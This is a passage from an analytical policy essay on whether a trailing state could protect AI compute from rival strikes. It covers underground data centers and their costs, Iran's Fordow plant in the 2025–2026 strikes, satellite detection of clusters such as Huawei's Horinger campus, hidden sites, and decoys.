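Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that burial could protect a large AI project. They are writing about a state bidding for dominance, which would need a bigger site than a trailing state trying to keep up.

Hendrycks and colleagues say, without citing a source, that building underground can take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, adding several years. If a one-gigawatt surface campus takes two years, and an underground one needs a year for surveys and access tunnels before the main digging and another year afterwards to finish the last halls, the underground campus would take about 3, 4.6 or 10.6 years, depending on how long the main digging takes. That is 1.5, 2.3 or 5.3 times as long as on the surface. Three to five times is therefore plausible for a new cavern, but closer to the slow end of the range. It is too pessimistic for an old mine,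 since Lefdal opened two years after its announcement, although only a small part of it was in use.

They also say, again without a source, that burial would raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Burying a one-gigawatt data center would not raise the total that high. At $38 billion per gigawatt, an eight-gigawatt project would cost about $300 billion above ground, and burying it would add about $30 billion in the middle case. The claim makes sense for a project that large, but most of the money would go on chips and equipment that the state would have to buy anyway.

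The delay from building underground would probably cost more than the added construction. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. If that loss scales with capacity, the 2.6-year delay in the middle case would cost a gigawatt site $13 billion, over three times the added construction cost. This is a commercial loss, and a state racing a rival would care more about the lost research.

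Their point about cooling is much better supported, because basic physics requires a gigawatt site to release its heat at the surface. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, likewise argue that leading data centers are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. Lefdal cools its halls with cold fjord water, and BeBeez describes 12 heat exchangers there with a combined capacity of 90 MW. A gigawatt site would need more than 130 such exchangers and far more water.

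Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that a buried site would be extremely hard to refit for ten times as many chips. This is true of a cavern that is full when it opens, because ten times the floor space would mean removing tens of millions of cubic meters of rock. A stock of compute that doubles every nine months also grows tenfold in 30 months, before the site in the middle case would open. But the state could replace old chips with more efficient ones in the same halls. Moving from Huawei's current chips to those at Colossus 2 would give about two and a half times the compute for the same electricity. A mine with empty halls also has room for more chips if its owners can bring in more power and cooling.

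The three authors also warn that a rival could sabotage the site during construction. They offer no example, but the work would be hard to hide. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so the middle case would produce 5.4 million cubic meters of rubble. At 15 cubic meters a load, that is 400 truckloads every working day for two and a half years. A comment defending the three authors' thesis, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, suggests that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data center before it is finished. An early strike would destroy few chips, because they arrive last. Hidden tampering with pumps, cables or control systems might do more damage, since it could go unnoticed until the site was full.

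### Could a determined state do it anyway?

Wildeford and Delaney reply that a sufficiently motivated military program might put hardened data centers underground, where they would be hard to reach with missiles or hacking. They don't estimate the cost. In his later essay, Delaney raises the same option for the United States but says the time and money it takes could let China catch up. A trailing state that built underground would risk falling further behind the leader.

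The estimate suggests they are right about feasibility. China builds tunnels on a huge scale, and even $12 billion is affordable for a program it considers vital. Time is the bigger obstacle. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, which describes the simulation of strikes on compute, estimates the delay from large attacks at one to five years. A state that left its chips in storage until a cavern was ready could lose about as much time as it would from an attack.

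A state can run its chips above ground while crews dig, instead of leaving them in storage. Moving them underground later would take them out of service for weeks or months rather than years. The program is exposed until the move, so this only works if the attack comes afterward. The same simulation's write-up predicts that strikes would push the defender to move its leading projects into hardened sites. A state that had already dug the halls could make that move much sooner.

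### Burying only part of the program

Burying a small part of the program may provide most of the benefit. Backups of model weights need only a guarded room in a tunnel, which costs almost nothing. Tencent's tunnels follow a similar principle on a larger scale, as would the Emirati plan for sensitive data. A site of about 20 MW, like Tencent's, could also house the most valuable research, because many experiments need few chips.

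A larger reserve cluster could continue training after an attack. In the middle case, building a 100-megawatt cavern would require removing 360,000 cubic meters of rock and cost about $370 million more than a surface site. Crews working on three rock faces at once could dig it in ten months. It would hold about 48,000 H100-equivalents with Huawei's current chips, or 118,000 with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2. The chips could do ordinary research in peacetime, so the state would not be paying for an idle cluster.

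Five such caverns with Huawei chips would hold about 13 percent of the compute that China had at home in April 2026. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of everything above ground but none of the buried chips, 22 percent of the compute would survive instead of 10 percent. The extra cost would be under $2 billion, and using old mines could reduce it further. Each site would need its own protected power and cooling for the surviving chips to run.

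## What deep burial achieved for Iran at Fordow

No state has yet bombed a buried data center, so the closest precedent is Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies inside a mountain. The United States attacked it in 2025 with its heaviest conventional bomb. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, while a bomb normally needs about 90 percent.

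### A reserve plant under 80 meters of rock

Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, has a much thinner cover of earth and concrete than Fordow. In 2009 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, that threats to bomb Natanz had led it to build a reserve plant where enrichment could continue after an attack. It put the plant in tunnels about 80 to 90 meters underground at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Fordow's two halls have room for about 3,000 centrifuges, compared with the roughly 50,000 Iran planned for Natanz. Western governments suspected that Iran wanted the plant for weapons, because 3,000 centrifuges are too few to fuel a power station but could make enough material for about one bomb a year.

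American, British and French intelligence agencies found the site during construction and watched it for several years. They could see the tunneling, but American officials said they became sure of its purpose only in early 2009, when the interior was taking shape. Iran admitted to the plant that September, apparently because it had learned that they knew about it. Four days later the three countries' leaders announced it publicly. Fordow began enriching uranium around the end of 2011, about five years after construction began. By then every likely attacker knew where it was, so its safety depended on the rock above it.

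The depth ruled out an Israeli air strike. Israel's fighters carry penetrating bombs of about 2.3 metric tons, which are far too light for such a target. In 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was nearing a "zone of immunity." The American GBU-57 bomb weighs six times as much as Israel's, and only the B-2 bomber carries it in service. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, later said that two Pentagon specialists began studying Fordow in 2009 and spent more than 15 years working out how to destroy it.

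### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025. On the first day it destroyed the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and the electricity supply for the whole site. A week later, the IAEA still knew of no damage at Fordow.

The United States joined the attack on June 22. Seven B-2s dropped 14 GBU-57s, 12 on Fordow and two on Natanz, and a submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. At Fordow, the crews aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts, which the Iranians had capped with concrete a few days before. According to Caine, the first bomb at each shaft broke the cap, the next four fell through the opening and exploded inside the complex, and the sixth was a backup in case another failed.

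The planners targeted the shafts, which let the bombs avoid most of the rock. This suggests that they didn't expect to get through the mountain. If a GBU-57 penetrates about 10 meters of hard rock, five in the same hole might reach 50 meters, well short of the halls.

Governments then disagreed about the result:

| Source of the estimate | Judgment |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early report | Sites damaged but not destroyed, program delayed by a few months |
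| Pentagon, in July 2025 | Program set back by around two years |
| Israel | Fordow inoperable, according to its atomic energy commission; the wider program damaged but not destroyed, according to intelligence officials |
| Iran | "Quite superficial" damage at first, later "significant and serious" |
| IAEA | "Enormous damage" at the three sites, with Fordow's centrifuges no longer working |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. The leaked report was a low-confidence judgment from the first days after the strikes. The estimated delays of months or years apply to Iran's whole program, so they also depend on how many centrifuges and how much uranium Iran had elsewhere. Most independent analysts thought Fordow itself had suffered severe damage, but they relied on satellite images, which showed only the surface.

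Whether the halls collapsed is still unknown. The plant could have stopped working even if every ceiling held, for three reasons:

- **Blast.** An explosion at the bottom of a shaft sends a pressure wave through the connecting tunnels, where it can tear apart pipes and machines a long way from the bomb.
- **Shock.** The rotors of Iran's older centrifuges turn about 1,000 times a second, so a jolt through the floor can throw them against their casings.
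- **Lost power.** When the electricity fails suddenly, the rotors slow down without control and may shake themselves to pieces.

The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, relied on the second reason when he said Fordow's centrifuges could no longer be working. Natanz illustrates the third. A few days after Israel cut the site's power, Grossi thought the outage alone had probably wrecked most of the roughly 15,000 centrifuges there. The IAEA had not yet found signs of direct hits on the underground halls.

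### Fordow since the strikes

Iran quickly resumed work at Fordow. *Iran Update*, from MCAC, an intelligence-sharing center in Maryland, describes July 2025 images that show new access roads and soil over all the bomb craters. One expert thought Iranian workers had reached the eastern tunnel entrance by July 1, though perhaps not the tunnel behind it.

They don't seem to have gone much further. In July 2026, satellite images showed no restoration work at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. Iran has a motive to say so, since a working plant would attract more bombs, but the images are consistent with the claim.

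Inspectors can't settle the matter because Iran won't let them in. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from November 13, according to which Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. In the 17 months since the strikes, inspectors have visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr.

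### The uranium that survived

Iran's enriched uranium has fared better than the plants that produced it. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency can no longer say how much of it exists or where it is. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe most of it is intact.

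Much of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. In 2025 American missiles closed the entrances there, but the US didn't try to destroy the tunnels themselves. A senior US general later told lawmakers that this was because the Pentagon didn't believe the GBU-57 could destroy the site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Pickaxe Mountain sees construction surge as US weighs underground strikes*, which cites CNN. Early in 2026 the IAEA saw vehicles regularly visiting an entrance. Iran then filled the entrances with soil, and by February 9 all of them were completely buried, as L'Orient Today's *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying sites amid US tensions* reports. The next war began less than three weeks later.

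Iran may also have an enrichment plant at Isfahan. It declared one to the IAEA on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe it is in the same tunnels, but the agency still doesn't know its exact location or whether it holds any nuclear material.

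### Buried sites in the war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. At Natanz, they damaged the entrance buildings of the underground plant within four days, and Iran reported further attacks on the site in March. Damaging an entrance is much easier than destroying an underground hall, and it has nearly the same effect while the defender can't safely dig.

Less protected sites did worse. An Israeli strike in March destroyed structures above and below ground at a complex called Min-Zadayi, according to Ynet's *Satellite images reveal renewed activity at nuclear site Israel struck in Iran* (2026), and by October workers were clearing the debris and making repairs. At Taleghan 2, near Tehran, Iran had rebuilt a facility that Israel bombed in 2024 and put a concrete shell around it. *Imagery Update* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026) found the shell almost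 complete in January. Israel evidently hit the site again in the war, because The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site* reports that by September Iran was rebuilding it again, with stronger blast protection.

The war doesn't seem to have reached Iran's enriched uranium. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026) reports that the IAEA had not changed its assessment in any major way after three months of fighting. In August, experts still thought Iran might have enough uranium for up to ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

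### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran's deepest known site, a tunnel complex in the granite under Pickaxe Mountain, two kilometers from Natanz, was not hit in either war. Iran began it in 2020 after saboteurs blew up a centrifuge workshop at Natanz. The Jerusalem Post's *What is in Pickaxe Mountain*, a Reuters explainer, estimates its depth at 100 meters or more. Ynet's *'Deeper, larger and more fortified'* (2026) puts it at 80 meters or more and suggests that even the GBU-57 might not reach it.

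Iran sped up the work after the 2025 strikes. CSIS found that within about three months Iran had built a wall around the whole site and was extending tunnel entrances and covering them with gravel and sand. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, reports more building in 2026 than in any earlier year. Crews have probably moved from digging to fitting out the interior. But after almost six years the site still isn't ready to enrich uranium, if that is what Iran wants it for.

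A bunker's depth is fixed once it is built, so it may offer less protection as bombs improve. The United States is looking for a way to penetrate the mountain, which President Trump threatened in July to "take out." The Jerusalem Post, again citing CNN, reports that the Air Force awarded a prototype contract for a successor to the GBU-57 in September 2025, and that four days before the 2026 war an official signed an emergency contract to repair an underground test site in New Mexico. CNN's sources linked the planned test to Iran's deepest facilities, though CNN couldn't confirm that it took place. The War Zone's *Work at underground test site a new indicator of possible strikes* describes another contract, for repairs to a damaged test tunnel by June 2027, so the work may go on for some time.

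The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* argues that Iran has two main ways to get equipment into the mountain. It can gather what survived elsewhere, which exposes valuable items to attack while workers dig them out and drive them to a closely watched site, or it can slowly build new equipment and check every part for sabotage.

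### What the rock was worth

Fordow operated for more than 13 years before anyone bombed it, although under a 2015 agreement it enriched no uranium for almost four of them. Diplomacy and the fear of a wider war must have protected it for some of that time, because the above-ground plant at Natanz also escaped bombing until June 2025.

The clearest benefit of depth was the nine days it gained Fordow, from June 13 to June 22. Israel destroyed the surface plant at Natanz on the first day but could do little to Fordow without American help. Burial also forced the United States to use 12 very large bombs, the full load of six bombers, on one small plant. Public estimates put the US stock of these bombs at a few dozen at most. The bombers flew in after Israel had spent more than a week destroying Iran's air defenses.

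Burial didn't keep the plant running once the strongest attacker decided to strike, and it couldn't protect the rest of the program. Israel destroyed workshops that made centrifuge parts and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, and the Institute for Science and International Security sees no sign that Iran can quickly rebuild what it lost. China would be in a similar position if it buried its clusters but left its chip and memory factories in the open.

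### How far the comparison holds for AI

China's situation differs from Iran's because the rival it fears is the only state that has the GBU-57, so protection against everyone else is worth little to it. But B-2s would have to cross much stronger air defenses in China, and no neighbor would have destroyed those defenses first.

A centrifuge plant is also far easier to bury than a large cluster because it gives off much less heat. Fordow had about 2,700 centrifuges in 2025. If each one and its share of the supporting equipment drew 300 watts, a generous guess, the plant needed about 0.8 megawatts. The computers at Huawei's Horinger campus draw over 200 times as much. Bombs got into Fordow through two ventilation shafts, and a cluster would need larger or more numerous openings to shed its heat. Engineers can reduce the danger by carrying the heat out in water pipes and putting bends and blast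 doors in the tunnels, so that no straight shaft leads to the chips. But an attacker could still hit the pumps and cooling equipment outside with ordinary missiles.

Chips would probably survive such an attack better than centrifuges. They have no spinning parts, so a power cut stops the calculation without wrecking the hardware. Racks on springs can absorb a lot of shaking, though leaking coolant might ruin some of them. A buried cluster is therefore easier to stop than Fordow was, but harder to destroy. Whether this leaves the owner better off depends on how soon it can restore power and cooling. Iran's experience is discouraging, because a rival that controls the air can attack again.

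Burial protected the uranium at Isfahan better than any other part of Iran's program, partly because Iran could seal the tunnels with soil and the uranium would stay usable. AI chips in a sealed tunnel would have no cooling and could not run, and they would fall behind as a rival added computing capacity. If the rival's capacity doubled every nine months, it would grow almost fourfold in 17 months, the time since the strikes on Fordow.

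Model weights are a better match for Iran's enriched uranium. Both are small enough to carry away, and engineers can also copy weights. The comparison fails for a partly finished training run. By the standard formulas for enrichment, uranium at 60 percent has already had about 99 percent of the work it needs to reach 90 percent. One group of some 170 of Iran's better centrifuges could finish enough for a bomb in about a month, in a building no bigger than a workshop. Training has no such shortcut, because the last third of a run takes as much computation as the first.

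Pickaxe Mountain is also relevant to the idea of running chips above ground until a cavern is ready. A 100,000-chip cluster has 1,400 racks, or 140 truckloads at ten racks a truck. Moving them would be routine in peacetime. After a first strike, the rival would be watching the tunnel entrance from space and each convoy would be a target, so a state that intends to use its caverns has to start moving the racks before a war begins.

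Burial might serve a trailing state better if it dug several small caverns instead of a single site like Fordow. If each cavern required 12 bombs, five would require 60, probably more than the United States has. Delivering them would take 30 bomber loads, and the United States has only about 20 B-2s. American planners would also need to locate the shafts at each site, which they had 15 years to study at Fordow.

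## Keeping the location of large clusters secret

An attacker has to find a cluster before bombing it. Western intelligence agencies found Fordow while Iran was still digging, though they took years to be sure of its purpose. A large AI data center is harder to hide than an enrichment plant because it needs far more electricity and gives off far more heat. Private researchers already find and measure such sites with commercial satellite images. A trailing state would have to hide its clusters from spy agencies with much better equipment.

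### What gives a data center away

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually first learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or existing databases. They then look for it in satellite images, sometimes knowing only the county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the area for newly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, they also found data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

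Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling equipment.** Rectangular units with large fans stand on the roof or around the building.
- **Backup generators.** Diesel engines stand in a neat row along the wall, often with visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation.** In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables. In China a building often covers it, but the cables still come out.

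Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers about 30 centimeters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million, but a major power has its own satellites and can narrow the search to places with high-capacity power lines.

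The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much power the computers use, because nearly all of that power turns into heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans, and then calculates

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI thinks 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify the equipment, as at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

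Heat can also show when a site starts running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises thermal satellite images to investors who want to know this without relying on the operator. American developers need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permits list the number and size of the engines. Many other countries publish less.

Other clues come from trade records, energy use and whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), suggest tracking key components through customs data and monitoring energy use, if necessary with grid data obtained by spies. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), add documents from data center suppliers and note that whistleblowers can help even when a developer divides its work among fairly small clusters.

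Chinese companies have leaks too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* analyzes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure and how it trains its models. Patient readers can also learn a lot by piecing together published details, as Naughton did with the Third Front.

### Huawei's Horinger campus from above

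Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how much outsiders can learn about a Chinese site. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI measured it. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so they probably hold ordinary servers. In the west and south zones, four finished buildings have dense cooling equipment on their roofs.

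Epoch AI then used dated images to judge when each building began to run.

| Date | What the images showed | What Epoch AI concluded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing in all three zones | Construction had begun |
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with colored traces on its cooling fans | Building 1 was running, at 42 MW |
| March 2026 | Apparent water vapor above Building 1, and a crane over Building 4 | Building 4 was not yet at full capacity |
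| May 2026 | Colored traces on Building 4's fans, and cars parked in front | Two buildings were running, at 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Colored traces on Building 5's fans | Three buildings were running, at 170 MW |

The colored traces appear because a satellite camera records each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan blade shows up in several places. The parked cars suggest that staff had started work.

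The four buildings have an estimated combined capacity of 286 MW, based on the cooling model. But only about 76 percent of the racks in the Horinger area are reportedly in use, so Epoch AI scales its estimates down to 76 percent, which gives about 216 MW for all four buildings and 170 MW for the three already running. To estimate when the last building will open, it used a local government announcement that the operator had completed an acceptance filing around September 23. Allowing three months to install the servers, it expects the building to open in December and bring the campus total to 104,000 H100-equivalents.

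No image shows the chips, so Epoch AI inferred their types and numbers from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. It estimated that the three running buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. The estimated total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, counting each 910C as roughly 0.76, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. That range is wide, so the compute is much less certain than the location.

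Observers can also use sales figures to estimate how many chips they have yet to find. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another campus in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 162,000 910Cs if it uses no other chips. The two campuses would then hold about 30 percent of the 910Cs sold by March, leaving about 640,000 in use or in storage elsewhere.

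### What the images leave out

Satellite images don't show what chips are calculating, so a cluster training a new model can look the same as one answering customers' questions. Ownership is also uncertain, and Epoch AI says the chips at the VNET campus are only "possibly" ByteDance's. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that the number and type of chips and their power use are hard to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists, which cites them, agrees about the chips but thinks images are good enough for broad estimates of capacity.

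Epoch AI's database is also incomplete. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range from 30 to 79 percent. It probably covers a smaller share of China's. Horinger, the VNET campus and Alibaba's Zhangbei site together have about 334,000 H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of the official Chinese total for June. Smaller sites attract less news, and some buildings, including those of Amazon's standard design, have no obvious fans outside.

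These gaps matter more to someone judging China's progress than to someone planning a missile strike. A planner who knows where the cooling plant and substation are can shut the site down without knowing which chips it holds or who rents them.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

The most useful public estimates come from research on verifying AI agreements, which covers what a state could hide from inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can find most data centers with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide them. They estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 MW. At smaller sites, the cooling equipment becomes harder to distinguish from ordinary cooling equipment.

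| Compute (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | How much it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Very unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | Found on 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin. It comes from one program for recognizing data centers in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

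Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals its sites, though they expect the upper end to be difficult to hide. They estimate a rough ceiling from chip ownership. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a company, and they guess that further work would leave about a million untraced. This ceiling is of little use for China, and a government could also move chips with a known owner into an unknown building. A million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt, which would be very hard to miss.

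The estimates assume Nvidia's H100. Huawei's current chips need about twice as much electricity for the same compute, so a 10 MW site would hold only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 210 MW, more than Horinger's computers use today. Hiding a cluster of a given capacity should get easier with time. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), note that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so in three years a site with the same power supply could hold four times as much compute.

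One hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be a valuable reserve. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of the rest of the compute China had at home in April, the hidden cluster would raise the surviving share from 10 to 15 percent.

**Many small sites.** Dividing all 1.8 million H100-equivalents among sites just under 10 MW would take about 375 sites if they all used Huawei chips. They would be hard to pick out among the world's data centers above 0.1 MW, which a 2023 study estimated at 10,000 to 30,000. But staff, suppliers or neighbors could expose any of them. If each site had a 1 percent chance of exposure in a year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would be exposed is 98 percent. The loss would be small, since on average fewer than four sites would be exposed. A leaked list of all the sites would be far worse, and someone has to keep such a list to deliver chips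 and pay bills. The sites would also suit experiments and running models better than pretraining, which would need methods that require little communication between sites.

A state might hide a cluster in a steelworks or aluminum smelter, where heavy power lines attract little notice because the plant may already draw hundreds of megawatts. Power records may not reveal the cluster either, since the state might generate the electricity covertly. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW and observe that some military ships have reactors of that size. Observers could still notice new cooling equipment, deliveries of chips, or a plant that uses as much power as before but ships less metal. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that active concealment has had little study, so any specific limit for such sites deserves little trust.

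*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a 100,000-chip training run in sealed capsules on the seabed, and considers underwater sites a less likely choice than underground or industrially disguised ones. It finds power and cooling manageable, since submarine cables already carry gigawatts and the water takes away the heat. The main obstacle is maintenance, because large clusters break down often and engineers can't get into a sealed capsule to reseat or clean network parts by hand. Satellites would probably miss the warm water but could observe the shipyards and cable-laying ships during construction. China's undersea projects are commercial, public and small. The first phase of its newest, off Shanghai, ran at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

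### Seeing the buildings and seeing the progress

Concealment may also affect whether a rival decides to attack at all. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, doubts that the United States and China can observe each other's AI progress well enough to base a policy of sabotage on it. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons:

1. Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can achieve more with less. American officials said DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025.
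2. A breakthrough could come too fast for spies to detect it and for leaders to respond.
3. Many laboratories at many sites would stretch any intelligence service.
4. Spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its technology, so the spying itself could raise tensions.

He worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, or that it might miss a new kind of model altogether.

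Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states follow the MAIM strategy. They also say that in most projections, AI-driven research takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. Today's leading projects also depend on enormous, hot data centers that nobody could hide from satellites. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, needs a few thousand construction workers and about two years to build, according to Epoch AI.

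Both sides can be right, because Arnold is mainly concerned with progress and his critics with buildings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting advanced AI development, makes a similar distinction in its essay *Refining MAIM*. The essay argues that a foreign government can't easily monitor a model's abilities, which even its developers struggle to predict, and that watching chip factories and large concentrations of compute would be more practical.

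A trailing state can therefore try to hide a site's purpose even if it can't hide the site. Suppose it has 23 known sites of equal size, and two of them do all its pretraining. A rival that knows which two will strike them first, but one that picks five sites at random has a 60 percent chance of missing both. An informer, or differences in size, cooling or staff, would improve the rival's odds. A cover story could also look suspicious, as Baker and colleagues remark of a big AI company claiming to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. The state can also add false targets to the real ones, but these raise separate problems.

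### What China discloses and withholds

The Chinese government publishes more about its computing capacity than it would if it were trying to hide it. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a figure of 788 exaflops for June 2025, which was released at a national conference and is consistent with the growth officials reported a year later. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's tour of data centers in May 2026 revealed new details of the plans for Inner Mongolia, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). The Horinger campus began with an official ceremony, and VNET has said publicly that its Ulanqab campus is oriented toward large language models and handles training work.

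Some data centers are landmarks. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) describes a Huawei data center built as a group of European-style buildings with a clock tower and a bridge.

Companies share less about who uses the chips. ByteDance, the biggest tenant, is private and publishes no annual report for investors, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's plan for its new site in Inner Mongolia became public through a Bloomberg report. ChinaTalk argues that Washington can't know how China uses its compute without better information about customers.

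The research firm SemiAnalysis has mapped more than 1,000 data centers in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that earlier estimates of the country's total capacity differed 15-fold. Their own building-by-building count comes to over 24 gigawatts. The firm identifies the tenants of each building but has not yet estimated AI capacity separately. China can therefore no longer hide most of its existing sites, but it could still hide new ones or move chips out of buildings that outsiders know about.

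### What secrecy costs

A secret program would have to give up much of what makes Chinese construction fast. Everlyn and colleagues report that China routinely delivers 100 MW data centers in under 12 months, using standard modules. Developers can also rent instead of building. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's data center capacity and rents nearly all of that share. A secret program couldn't openly invite bids or rent from landlords that report to foreign investors. With fewer approved suppliers, a missing part could hold up the whole project. If secrecy added six months, a rival whose compute doubled every nine months would increase its compute by about 60 percent during the delay.

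Recruiting would suffer as well. The program couldn't advertise its work, and researchers who joined might be unable to publish or to tell a later employer what they had done. Some would join anyway out of patriotism or for high pay, but losing good candidates does the most harm to a state that is already behind. Vetting everyone also takes time.

Funding may be the largest difficulty. An ordinary AI company uses part of its compute to serve customers, whose payments help cover the cost of the rest. In the simulation of strikes described earlier, that part is 37 percent for a leading developer. At a secret site the size of Horinger, the same share would be about $2.4 billion of equipment and buildings, and it would bring in no revenue. Researchers could use those chips instead, but the money for them would have to come from elsewhere. Chinese companies have little to spare. Alibaba, Tencent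 and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and all three spent more cash than they took in. The government would probably have to pay for most secret sites.

Hiding only a site's purpose costs much less than hiding its location too, because the operator can still rent space, hire openly and sell spare capacity. The main expense is keeping the staff who know about the secret work apart from those who don't.

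## Decoys, from Kosovo to Ukraine

A state that can't hide its real clusters can try to surround them with decoys, cheap objects that a rival mistakes for valuable ones. Decoys can waste the attacker's weapons and draw attention away from real targets. An attacker that knows there are decoys also has to doubt its information, including its reports of what it has destroyed.

### What a perfect decoy is worth

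Without decoys, k strikes on N equal sites, each with a chance p of success, leave an expected surviving share of 1 − kp/N. Suppose the state adds D decoys that the attacker can't tell from the real sites. Each strike then has only an N/(N + D) chance of being aimed at a real site, so the attacker disables kp × N/(N + D) real sites on average. Dividing by N gives the lost share, so the expected surviving share is

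1 − kp/(N + D)

With five real sites and five strikes that are each 80 percent likely to succeed, 20 percent of the compute survives on average. Adding five perfect decoys raises this to 60 percent. The share drops to 33 percent if spies expose four of the decoys, and to 20 percent if the attacker can make ten strikes, even if every decoy stays convincing.

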